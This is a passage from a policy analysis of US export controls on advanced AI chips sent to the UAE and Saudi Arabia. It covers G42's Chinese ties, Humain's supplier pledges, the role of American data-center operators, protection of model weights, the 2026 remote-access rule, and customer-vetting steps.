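In February 2024 G42 announced that its investment arm had sold all its holdings in Chinese companies, including the ByteDance stake. Gallagher welcomed the news, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

That July, Bloomberg (2024) reported that another Abu Dhabi investment firm, Lunate, had taken over management of 42XFund, which it said held stakes in units of ByteDance and the Chinese retailer JD.com. Lunate belongs to International Holding Company (IHC), a conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. His private investment firm, Royal Group, owns most of IHC and is also the parent company of G42. If 42XFund had sold everything to outsiders in February, it would have had no Chinese stakes for Lunate to manage.

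Bloomberg's sources could not say exactly what G42 had agreed to do with its Chinese assets under its understanding with BIS, so it is unclear whether the transfer broke a promise. G42 may have kept its word if it agreed only to hold no Chinese shares itself. But if Washington wanted the sheikh to have no financial interest in Chinese technology companies, the transfer did not accomplish that.

Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* takes the harsher view that G42 moved the holdings to obscure its ties to Beijing. The report is a partisan attack on the Trump family's dealings with the UAE, and its evidence for this claim is the same Bloomberg story.

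The shares were probably a minor security risk. At the price G42 paid, $100 million bought about 0.05% of ByteDance. That is too little to give the sheikh much reason to smuggle chips to the company, or to give Beijing much leverage over him, since he chairs a $250 billion conglomerate. The transfer is more worrying as a sign of how G42 interprets its commitments. If G42 met a demand to divest by moving assets to a sister company, it could do the same when told to remove equipment.

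Washington has since become more relaxed about such ties. In January 2026 MGX, the Abu Dhabi AI fund, took 15% of TikTok's US business under a divestiture plan that needed US government approval. The plan was meant to reduce ByteDance's control over the app, but ByteDance kept a minority share, so MGX and ByteDance are now business partners.

### The missile allegation

The Financial Times reported on October 25, 2025, that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had given Huawei technology that China used to improve two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. Two sources said the technology included software to optimize the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. The upgrade extended the missiles' range, which would help Chinese fighter jets against American ones in a war over Taiwan.

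G42 called the claims "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent", as quoted in The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025).

Nobody has published the underlying intelligence. American officials disagreed about whether G42 knew the technology would help the Chinese military, and Middle East Eye notes that the UAE may not have broken any laws. The Senate Democrats described the technology G42 provided as American. That would be a more serious charge, since G42 might then have needed a US license, but neither Middle East Eye nor The Week includes it in its account of the Financial Times story.

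Even if the allegation is true, it concerns events before G42's 2023 pledges, so it does not show that the company broke them. But it does make the company's "categorical" denial of links to China's military harder to accept at face value.

Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Washington research institute FDD, described the report as unconfirmed in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), but still urged the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE and revoking existing licenses. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, had reportedly warned Emirati officials that it was "one strike and you're out". The Trump administration nevertheless approved G42's 35,000 chips on November 19, less than four weeks after the story, and said that BIS would monitor compliance, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch,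 2025).

### Humain and Saudi Arabia

Humain's promise is newer and narrower. In October 2025, while the company was waiting for its first license, its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said it had given American officials detailed guarantees, including that it would not buy Huawei equipment. "In our case, I will never do that," he told an interviewer, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). The other guarantees are not public. BIS may have made the Huawei guarantee a license condition the following month, but neither side has confirmed it.

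Humain seems to be keeping the promise so far. A site it began operating in August 2026 runs on processors from AMD and network equipment from Cisco, both American companies, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026).

However, Amin's promise covers only purchases, and Humain can acquire Chinese ties in other ways. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, PIF, confirms that Humain has absorbed the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI). SCAI (2022) announced a joint venture with SenseTime, a Hong Kong-based AI company known for facial recognition, whose Beijing arm has been on the Entity List since 2019. PIF put about $207 million into the venture, SenseTime MEA, according to Middle East AI News' *King Saud University, SenseTime MEA launch AI innovation centre*. The venture was still opening new projects in the kingdom after SCAI joined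 Humain. It is unclear whether Humain now holds the Saudi share. If it does, then even without buying anything from Huawei, it is in business with a Chinese company that Washington has blacklisted.

Chinese equipment could also reach Humain through Aramco, the state oil company. Aramco recently completed its purchase of 49% of Humain for $2.6 billion, and both Aramco and PIF will contribute assets and staff, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). If those assets include Chinese servers or switches, Humain will own them without having bought them. BIS could address this in the next license by banning the presence of such equipment instead of its purchase.

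Outside Humain, Chinese companies are well established in the Saudi market. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023. Alibaba's cloud division operates there through a joint venture with STC, the national telecom company. STC has used Huawei equipment in its 5G network, and its subsidiary Center3 is Humain's partner in a new Riyadh data center. Humain can choose the servers for that building, but Humain's promise doesn't apply to the equipment Center3 uses elsewhere.

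### Does exclusion protect the technology?

The security argument for exclusion has four premises:

1. Beijing can use Chinese equipment to spy, with or without the manufacturer's help.
2. The equipment is somewhere from which a spy could reach valuable things, such as model weights.
3. Once it is gone, China has no other route that is just as easy.
4. The operator will keep it out after the American chips have arrived.

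Beijing could plausibly use Huawei equipment for espionage, but this is disputed. American officials allege that Huawei has ties to China's military and that its devices expose customers to spying, which Huawei denies. Even without a hidden back door, a supplier that writes the software updates and sends in the maintenance engineers has opportunities to spy that an outsider lacks.

The information a spy could reach through Chinese equipment depends on where the equipment is. A server running a model holds the weights in its memory, and the switches between servers carry data that operators often leave unencrypted for speed. Chinese hardware in either position would be a serious danger, so removing it from the data center itself is important.

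The case for keeping Chinese equipment out is weaker when the data center itself has none but connects to a national network that Huawei built. The UAE is close to this situation. Its telecom company Etisalat hired Huawei to build 5G towers in 2019, and Emirati organizations signed several more deals with Huawei in 2023 and early 2024, according to The Washington Institute. American officials worry about espionage when US and Chinese companies work within the same networks. But a well-run data center encrypts what it sends outside, so a spy on the carrier's network could see who is communicating, when and how much, but couldn't read the model weights. The spy could also cut the connection or look for badly protected machines at the edge of the site. These risks are real but much smaller, and Washington has tolerated them. BIS gave G42 license-free status even though G42's promises do not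 cover Etisalat's network.

The third premise is the weakest, because China can also try to recruit an employee, hack American equipment or rent computing time under a false name. If the missile allegation is true, the technology left G42 through an ordinary business relationship, and a ban on Huawei servers would not have stopped it. BIS seems to have understood this when it approved chips for a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE in September 2024. According to Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*, Microsoft had to keep out people working for the Chinese government or for any organization with headquarters in China. That condition may have lapsed in July 2026.

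Operators' interests will mostly determine whether they keep Chinese equipment out. G42 wants BIS to renew its status in April 2027, and it has built its business around Nvidia and Microsoft, so it would gain little from reinstalling Huawei servers. Cheap Chinese network gear for a remote site would be more tempting, particularly if the campus is split up because of the war.

Washington also has the commercial aim of taking customers from Huawei. In June 2024, Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, called the Microsoft deal "a positive development" because it offered an alternative to Huawei (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*). This aim applies whether or not Huawei's equipment is safe. If G42 buys American servers, Huawei loses revenue and an important reference customer, and Emirati engineers learn to work with American systems.

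The aims of displacing Huawei and preventing espionage can conflict. To displace Huawei, Washington should sell as many chips as possible, but each additional data center gives spies another target. The fear that Abu Dhabi would otherwise turn to Huawei is a good reason to offer the Emiratis something, but not a basis for deciding how strict the conditions should be.

The difference between the aims is clearest when a Chinese AI model runs on American chips. Suppose Core42 downloads a model from China's DeepSeek and runs it on Nvidia processors for a local bank. This would break none of G42's known promises, because it involves no Chinese equipment, shareholder or customer. The espionage risk is modest if the model runs on Core42's own machines, because the weights do not send data to China by themselves, but the model could still write insecure code. The commercial result is mixed, since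 Nvidia has sold the chips but DeepSeek has won a user that an American developer might have had.

Xiao used DeepSeek to argue for closer cooperation. In June 2024 he told American officials that without G42's help, DeepSeek's technology could soon threaten America's lead in AI. Many of them thought he was exaggerating until DeepSeek's release seven months later shocked Silicon Valley.

### What an inspector can see

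The exclusion of Chinese equipment is easiest to check inside a data center. An inspector can compare serial numbers with purchase records and see which company made each switch. The inspector can't tell from one visit what the operator will install later, but large equipment is hard to hide and slow to replace.

Components are harder to exclude because Chinese companies such as Innolight make many of the optical transceivers that connect Nvidia's own systems. A literal ban on Chinese hardware would therefore cover some American products. A workable condition has to name the kinds of equipment or the manufacturers it covers. Amin's promise names a manufacturer, but an inspector who applied it literally would have to ignore a rack from ZTE, another Chinese network supplier.

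An inspector can see the router at the edge of the site and the line that leaves the building. But the US government needs the carrier's cooperation, or intelligence from its own agencies, to learn what equipment the carrier uses beyond that point.

Checking shareholdings requires ownership records, not a visit to the server hall, and the records can be confusing or wrong even when they exist. In 2024 IHC, a listed company, stated in a filing that it had acquired a controlling stake in G42. A spokesperson then told Bloomberg that the deal had needed approvals and never went through. An American official who wants to trace a minority stake in ByteDance through several private funds will need documents that only the sheikh's companies can supply.

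## Operation by American companies

The US and Emirati governments presented the Abu Dhabi campus as a site that American companies would help run when they announced it in May 2025. No published rule sets how much of the campus those companies must run or defines what running it means. Before July 2026, BIS could settle such questions in individual licenses, as it did for a Microsoft site in 2024. The July rule lets eight American companies bring in chips without a license, but it doesn't reserve any of the work or computing power for them.

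### Who does what

People may call a data center American-operated when an American company fills any one of five roles:

- The owner of the building hires the guards, decides who gets through the gate and controls the power and cooling.
- The owner of the chips can sell them, move them or pledge them to a bank.
- The operator of the servers installs and repairs the machines, so its technicians handle the hardware every day.
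- The holder of the administrator credentials can create accounts, assign machines to customers, change the software and delete records, all from another continent if necessary.
- The main customer fills the machines with its own models and data.

Chip diversion depends mostly on who works at the site, because someone has to carry the chips out. Remote access and the theft of AI models depend more on who holds the credentials. An American company could hold every password at a site where all the guards and technicians work for a Gulf company.

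| Role | Stargate UAE | Microsoft's UAE data centers | Humain's projects with xAI and Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | G42 | Not published for each site | Not published |
| Owner of the chips | Probably G42, at least at first | Microsoft | Not published |
| Operator of the servers | OpenAI and Oracle, as announced | Microsoft | Not published |
| Holder of the credentials | Not published | Presumably Microsoft | Not published |
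| Main customer | OpenAI | Microsoft's cloud customers, some of them through G42 | xAI at its own site; not published for Amazon's |

G42 (2025) says it is building the Stargate UAE cluster for OpenAI. The partners announced in May 2025 that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. But G42 holds the approval for 35,000 chips, and its chief executive said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts into service, according to TNW. G42 therefore probably owns the first chips, which American companies run in a building that G42 also owns.

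Microsoft's sites are the clearest example of operation by an American company. Under the 2024 arrangement, Microsoft managed the chips, while G42 could sell Microsoft services that ran on them, according to TipRanks' *White House weighs large chip sale to Emirati AI firm G42*, which summarizes a New York Times report.

*Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others strike deals with Saudi Arabia's Humain* reports that Amazon was among the US companies that agreed to work with Humain in May 2025. xAI announced a large data center with Humain that November. The partners have presented these as joint projects, and it is unclear how they will divide the roles at each site. The licenses may partly clarify this. Humain has to meet BIS's conditions as the end user if it buys chips and rents them to xAI, while Amazon has to meet them if it brings in its own chips.

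*U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that without effective governance and lasting American leverage, the Gulf projects could end up "technically American, but strategically unaligned". That could happen at a site where the American company is only the customer.

### What Microsoft's licenses cover

Microsoft has published how much computing power its UAE licenses allow. Under the Biden administration, it built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips in the country, using a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025, the Trump administration approved GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s.

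An A100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so a chip that does the work of three A100s counts as three. The conversion depends on the kind of work, and Microsoft did not publish its formula. A GB300 processor does about 8 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an A100, but its total processing performance (TPP) score is about 12 times as high because TPP also reflects speed on numbers with fewer bits. The 60,400 A100-equivalents are therefore probably between 5,000 and 7,500 actual GB300s. Including cooling, they would draw about 15 to 20 megawatts, less than 1 percent of the capacity of a 5-gigawatt campus.

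Information about the conditions of the September 2024 license comes from sources who described it to Axios. Microsoft had to block access to the facility by people from Country Group D:5 and people on BIS's Entity List. Another source said Microsoft also had to block anyone under Treasury Department sanctions. The license prohibited anyone from using the facility to train models for people from D:5 countries.

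The reported wording leaves some difficult cases:

- An engineer in China logs in to repair a server. Axios's sources said the bar covered people physically in China, who obviously can't walk into a building in Abu Dhabi. The license must therefore have covered access over a network as well as through the door.
- A Chinese citizen works for Microsoft in Dubai. She is from a D:5 country, but she isn't in China and doesn't work for a Chinese organization. The answer depends on whether "from" means nationality, and the license itself presumably defines it.
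- A Lebanese electrician comes to fix the cooling. Lebanon is also in D:5, as are Iraq and Russia, and many of their citizens work in the UAE. A bar based on nationality would exclude a good part of the local workforce.
- G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, visits the site. BIS normally goes by a person's most recent citizenship, which in his case is Emirati, so he could go in.
- A Chinese company runs a finished model at the site. The reported ban covers only training, so it would not apply, although other conditions might.

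Microsoft has had license-free status since July 2026, so these conditions may no longer bind it.

### The split between G42 and American companies

In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US and the UAE were negotiating a plan to let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year through 2027. About a fifth, or up to roughly 100,000 a year, would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers in the region, according to Invezz's *US considers deal to let UAE import over a million advanced Nvidia* (2025). Neither government has published this split as a commitment.

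At first, Washington approved licenses in an order that fitted the plan. Microsoft got its license in September 2025, and G42's approval followed in November. Early that month, before G42's approval, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that G42's day "should come", according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025). Smith also said that Microsoft had been close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE.

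The Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s for G42, roughly five to seven times what it had approved for Microsoft two months earlier. Other American companies also got licenses that autumn, but their quantities aren't public, so the total American share could be much larger than Microsoft's alone.

Reports also differ on which chips the plan counted. Invezz identifies them as H100s, while TNW describes them as Nvidia's latest. A GB300 is equivalent to between 2.5 and 4 H100s. In one approval, G42 therefore received about a full year's share if the plan counted H100s, or about a third of that if it counted the newest chips.

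Stargate UAE also complicates the division of chips between G42, which gets one-fifth, and American companies, which get four-fifths. G42 is building the cluster for OpenAI, so its first chips count toward G42's share if Washington counts by owner, but toward the American share if it counts by customer. Under the second method, American companies could reach their full share without owning any chips in the UAE.

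G42 seems to have had similar plans for the rest of the campus. In September 2025 it was trying to sign up Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI as tenants, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). Google and Microsoft were the closest to committing to buy computing capacity, but none of the five had signed.

Since July 2026, the split has been even less binding. The rule sets no ratio or ceiling for G42 or the American companies, and BIS no longer receives license applications that would let it keep count.

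On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened to tax US companies that build data centers overseas, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026). The threat gives American companies a reason to build less, and a tax that covered the Gulf would penalize the companies that Washington wanted to put in charge there. American companies might still rent computing power from G42, but G42 would own more of the chips.

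### Could G42 become an American company?

BIS has also suggested that the Emirati companies could become American themselves. G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their license-free status if they "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027", according to the preamble of the July rule in the Federal Register. BIS did not define "U.S. companies". Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language and didn't know how G42 could meet the condition.

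The clause gives G42 less assurance than it seems to, because the regulation's automatic expiry applies whatever the two companies have become by then. US companies outside the eight on the list also still have to apply for a license in the UAE. BIS would have to act in every case. The text of the rule doesn't guarantee that American ownership would remove the need for renewal, although TNW argues that such ownership is attractive because it is the only structure that would do so.

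The November rule comes closest to defining an American company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) words the rule's exemption for American companies in five other countries to cover those headquartered in the United States or with an ultimate parent headquartered there. The July rule also describes the eight listed companies as "U.S.-headquartered". BIS hasn't said it would apply this test to G42, but the test is useful for comparing the options.

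An incorporation test would be the easiest to meet. G42 could register in Delaware within days and keep its offices, managers and owners in Abu Dhabi. The company would then be easier to sue in the United States, but it would fail a headquarters test, and Sheikh Tahnoon would still control it.

Selling a majority of the shares would be a bigger change but might not transfer control. Several American funds could together own 51% of G42 while the sheikh kept special voting shares or the right to appoint the board. If no single fund controlled G42, it would have no American parent and would fail the test unless it also moved its headquarters.

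A company passes the test in the November rule if it has either a US headquarters or a US parent. If Microsoft, for example, bought control of G42, G42 would pass, and an American board would answer for what G42 did with its chips. But G42 would also pass if it moved its head office to New York, even if the sheikh's Royal Group still owned it.

EnterpriseAM also raises the possibility of putting the most sensitive parts of G42 under American control with a separate board. The Pentagon already accepts similar arrangements from foreign-owned defense contractors, in which American citizens run the business and the foreign owner gives up most of its control. G42's unit would have to own the chips in the UAE and hold the credentials, and BIS would probably have to add it to the list. An ordinary American subsidiary evidently isn't enough, because G42 already has US-based entities. If the aim is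 security, this option is the most promising of the four because it directly limits who can access the machines.

But security may not be the only aim. EnterpriseAM notes that the deadline also gives Washington something to trade in wider economic talks, and that the Trump administration has taken a stake in Intel and may want one in G42.

In July 2026, Emirati officials indicated that G42 planned to become a US company owned mostly by American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. By September, G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies or setting up a new company in the United States, but had made no final decision, according to TNW's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. G42 has since told EnterpriseAM only that it already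 has "substantial ties to the United States" and keeps its options under review.

The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that she expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring. That seems the likelier outcome, because becoming an American company would hurt G42's business. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments and banks that want to keep legal control of their data, but US law enforcement can use a warrant to get data from an American company wherever the data is stored. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, said American ownership would "fatally compromise the core pitch".

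### Does an American operator make a site safer?

The argument for an American operator is that it answers to US courts, controls who can access the machines, and has a reputation to protect.

An American company is subject to US courts wherever its servers are, and BIS can fine it. US courts have less power over G42, so Microsoft looked for another way to hold it to their 2024 agreement. Microsoft can impose financial penalties on G42, enforce them through arbitration in London and seize assets in many countries, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*.

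An American company in Abu Dhabi has to obey Emirati law as well as American law. Suppose the security services order Microsoft's local staff to open a server hall. A US court could punish Microsoft for complying, but the staff could face arrest if they refused. Microsoft could cancel the site's credentials from its headquarters near Seattle, which would protect any data that was still encrypted. Canceling them wouldn't protect the chips, because whoever held the building could wipe the servers and reuse them.

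There is no public report of such an order, and the UAE would risk its future chip supply by giving one. But Sheikh Tahnoon's two jobs create an unusually direct conflict of interest, because G42 is Microsoft's partner and wants to be its landlord.

At a data center that G42 owns, the American operator can screen its own technicians, but it relies on G42's checks or on escorts for everyone else. Any data center needs electricians, cleaners, guards and delivery drivers, and at a G42 site many of them would work for G42 or its contractors. Microsoft has almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, of 40 nationalities, and nearly 100 of its employees there are engineers. Most of these people have no reason to enter a server hall.

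Strict controls are also possible without an American operator. In The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), Core42's chief executive says the company's Regulated Technology Environment guards against both physical diversion and unauthorized access to the systems. American companies also make serious mistakes. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. A US government review board blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft.

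That episode is also a fair test of the argument from reputation. Microsoft was embarrassed, but it kept its government contracts, and BIS later licensed it to ship chips to the UAE. Concern for reputation protects security best when customers can leave and breaches become public. A company that found a small breach in Abu Dhabi might prefer to fix it quietly. Microsoft also has a reputation to protect with the Emiratis. It plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE from 2023 to 2029, and Smith sits on G42's board.

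I would still expect an American operator to reduce the risk of ordinary smuggling.

A large public company keeps detailed inventories, has little to gain from selling a few racks illegally, and could lose its license-free status if it did. These factors make illegal sales less likely, but they don't address theft of AI models or attacks from the air.

### Protecting model weights

American companies' use of a site can make the chips safer, but it can also give spies more to steal, because the companies bring valuable model weights with them. If OpenAI serves customers from Abu Dhabi, it has to keep working copies of its models there. A G42 site that ran only freely downloadable models would hold no secret weights.

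The weights are also easy to carry. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. Operators encrypt the weights in storage, but the processor has to decrypt them to use them. In May 2024, Smith told Reuters that nobody could yet encrypt weights while they were in use, and that promising methods were at least a year away, according to Free Malaysia Today. One alternative Microsoft considered was a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data center with its own entry restrictions.

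Nvidia's recent chips offer confidential computing, which keeps a model's weights encrypted until they reach the processor and stops even the site's administrators from reading them there. This protects well against a stolen password but less well against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University defeated related protections by attaching cheap equipment to a server's memory. Guards and locked rooms therefore still matter, as does who employs the guards.

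An operator can also limit how fast data leaves the building. Text answers use very little bandwidth, so the limit can be low. If a group of servers could send out only 10 megabits per second, copying a terabyte would take more than nine days, which would give the operator time to notice. The limit would not prevent a technician from carrying out a drive.

The surest way to protect the most valuable models is to keep them in the United States, and American developers now largely decide whether to do so. When BIS deleted the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it also removed the planned export control on the weights of certain advanced models, according to Holland & Knight and Morrison Foerster. OpenAI can weigh the risk to its own business when it decides which models to send to Abu Dhabi, but it has less reason to consider the harm to the United States if China gets a copy.

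### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

Amazon divides its data centers in each region into separate zones, so that a fire or power failure in one doesn't bring down the others. The Iranian strikes of March 2026 damaged two of its zones in the UAE. In September, Amazon said it could not restore access to resources and data held only in one of its UAE zones, according to EnterpriseAM.

Iran also struck an Amazon data center in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the site because it had "played a key role in providing intelligence to the US military". Whether or not that was true, the stated reason for the attack was partly Amazon's nationality and its American government customers. An American operator may therefore make a site more of a target. Using an Emirati operator instead might not help much, since Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42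 owns, and the UAE has fought alongside the United States.

Having an American company run a data center helps customers recover from disruptions. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that a hyperscaler can move work to its data centers in other countries fairly easily, while a government that runs its own servers may have nowhere to move it. Moving the work protects the service but leaves the chips where they are.

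Ordinary site security is of little use here because fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers are built to stop people and trucks. They cost between $5 million and $20 million, according to consultants cited by EnterpriseAM. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected to the July rule on similar grounds, telling the Wall Street Journal that the UAE's help against Iran did not prove it could keep a data center secure.

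A military strike on a data center can also make it easier to divert chips. Firefighters, soldiers and salvage crews enter a site that normally admits only screened staff, and the cameras and door locks may have no power. If 50 chips are missing afterward, the operator has to work out from the wreckage whether the fire destroyed them or someone stole them.

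## Vetting customers and limiting what the chips are used for

To keep Chinese companies from using Gulf chips remotely, a data-center operator has to know who its customer is, who owns or controls that customer, and what the customer runs on the chips. A company can pass one of these checks and fail the others. For example, a software firm in Dubai could use its real name and hold a valid trade license, but belong to a parent in Shenzhen through two holding companies and train a language model on chips it said it wanted for weather forecasting. Checking the trade license would not reveal the parent company or the real use of the chips.

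US officials believe Chinese companies already rent chips abroad to get around the export controls. They have accused the developer Moonshot AI of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centers, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

### When renting a chip counts as an export

The EAR clearly cover diversion, because the chips move to another place or another holder. Renting is harder to bring under the EAR. BIS used to advise that they did not apply to renting, and it abandoned that advice in stages between May 2025 and November 2026.

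In May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued a policy statement on model training. According to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), US persons, including American citizens and companies, may need a license to help train a model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An American engineer in Abu Dhabi could therefore break the law by doing such work without a license, even if every chip had arrived legally. BIS also told exporters to look harder at data centers above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and any major Gulf site exceeds that. But a Chinese company could apparently still rent chips for an ordinary commercial model.

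BIS's guidance of May 31, 2026, covered buying chips but left open who could rent them. BIS had not suspended its 2023 license requirement for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Exporters had been unsure whether the requirement still applied after BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule. BIS added that legitimate data-center operators did not have to stop using or servicing the chips they already had.

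BIS addressed renting directly in its remote-access rule of November 19, 2026. According to WilmerHale, BIS treats a data center's change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as an in-country transfer, even though the chips don't move. American operators are not exempt. Operators that were already over the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

The limit of 12 million TPP is low for current hardware. National Law Review calculates that it equals 223 of Nvidia's B300 processors, which would fit in four GB300 racks. BIS adds together the computing power that companies from D:5 countries and Macau use at a site, and it treats several sites as one if they share work over a network. Nvidia's own limit is much looser. It now refuses to sell to buyers that rent more than half of their processors to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit. At a 200-megawatt site with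 about 70,000 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's policy would let Chinese companies rent about 35,000, but BIS would require a license starting with the 223rd.

However, BIS's limit covers how much capacity a tenant has at any one time, but not how long the tenant can use it. A Chinese company with 222 B300s could use about 1.9 million chip-hours in a year. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. If a B300 does the work of 2.5 H800s, the company could repeat that run in about seven months without triggering the rule. V3 is now an old model, but it was good enough to alarm American officials at the time.

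The rule also covers indirect customers. If an Emirati startup trains a model for a Chinese company, or supplies it with finished models, the startup's computing power counts toward the limit, according to Holland & Knight. It is unclear whether this applies to a startup that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download.

Minority ownership is another difficult case. If a Chinese company holds 30% of a Dubai AI firm and nobody else holds more than 10%, the firm seems to fall outside the license requirement because it has its headquarters in Dubai and no majority parent. But BIS expects suppliers to identify direct and indirect "ownership or control", and Holland & Knight thinks this may widen the meaning of a parent company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and treats as covered any company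 owned or controlled by people or companies in a D:5 country. A careful operator would ask BIS before signing the contract.

An Iraqi phone company that rents four GB300 racks would put its operator over the limit, just as a Chinese one would, because Iraq is also on the D:5 list in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and posts. A Chinese online retailer can use any number of Emirati chips to decide which shoes to show a shopper, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. If the retailer also uses those chips to write product descriptions, the exception no longer applies. The exception may also be temporary. Katten found a passage in the rule's preamble stating that operators serving recommender systems will need a license after 90 days.

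The November rule covers only data centers outside the United States, as National Law Review points out, because chips in an American data center have not been exported. A Chinese company that is too large a customer for a data center in Abu Dhabi can therefore still rent the same amount of computing power in Virginia, at least under this rule.

### The bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to license remote access and penalize violations. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025. McCormick's office said in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that the Export Control Reform Act does not explicitly address remote access. IAPS's *Remote Access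 Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank where Grunewald works, supports the bill but calls the Senate's definition of cloud services too narrow.

The Senate had still not passed the Remote Access Security Act in November. On December 3, the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Eastland does not list the act among them in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. If the act hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

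The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore bases its control over renting on its own reading of a 2018 law that the bill's sponsors think Congress needs to amend. BIS credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

### Checking a customer, step by step

When the two governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, they promised to improve know-your-customer checks together, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. They did not explain who would approve the cloud providers that could use the site, or on what grounds. Such approval also covers only the providers, which have to vet their own customers, such as startups that rent chips from them.

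Before July 2026, BIS could write those checks into an Emirati operator's license, and it can still do so for Humain and QAI. Avellar and Grunewald describe what a thorough check by a chip exporter would involve, and a cloud operator could follow mostly the same steps.

The operator first checks the customer's identity by collecting its legal name, registration number, address and directors and comparing them with the local business register. A shell company usually passes this check because its registration is genuine, even though it has no business of its own. A reseller also passes because it is a real company, but the operator may never learn who is using the chips.

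The operator then asks for the chain of parent companies and the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control the business or profit from it. Owners may hold shares in someone else's name. A lender or a dominant customer can also control a company without owning any of it, and many registers do not publish owners at all. Commercial software can search filings in many countries for hidden links, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that a tool with old or incomplete data will miss a sophisticated structure.

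The operator then compares every name with US government lists. These include:

- the Entity List and the Military End-User List
- the Treasury Department's sanctions lists
- the Denied Persons List, of people and companies that have lost their export privileges
- the Unverified List, of parties whose legitimacy BIS has been unable to confirm

A new shell company won't be on any of the lists. Most ordinary Chinese companies won't be either, although the November rule covers them because of where they are headquartered. An operator that checks only the lists could truthfully report no match for a customer based in Beijing.

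The customer also has to state what it will use the computing power for, and the operator compares that with the customer's line of business. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biology lab that uses far more computing power than its work seems to need. But a front company can describe itself as an AI developer, which would justify almost any amount of computing. Its backers can also buy an existing company with a suitable history.

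Customer information can be out of date within months. A customer can change owners or start a different project after it signs, and Avellar and Grunewald consider enhanced KYC checks useful only as a screen before the sale. Resellers are especially hard to monitor because the operator sees one account with steady use even when the reseller's tenants change. Katten recommends that contracts prohibit resale to restricted companies and give the operator the right to audit, suspend or terminate. The operator can then demand the reseller's customer list, though it still has to judge whether the list is accurate.

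Avellar and Grunewald rate both enhanced KYC checks and outside audits of a company's KYC work as medium in effectiveness, meaning they provide real assurance but a sophisticated actor can get around them. An auditor can catch an exporter that skipped a step or avoided awkward questions, which BIS's guidance calls "self-blinding". The auditor is less likely to notice that a customer lied to the exporter, because the two rely largely on the same documents.

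Since November, chip suppliers have also had to obtain a data center's checks on its customers, and a refusal counts against them. That gives operators a strong reason to answer the supplier's questions, but it doesn't stop them from giving false answers backed by convincing paperwork.

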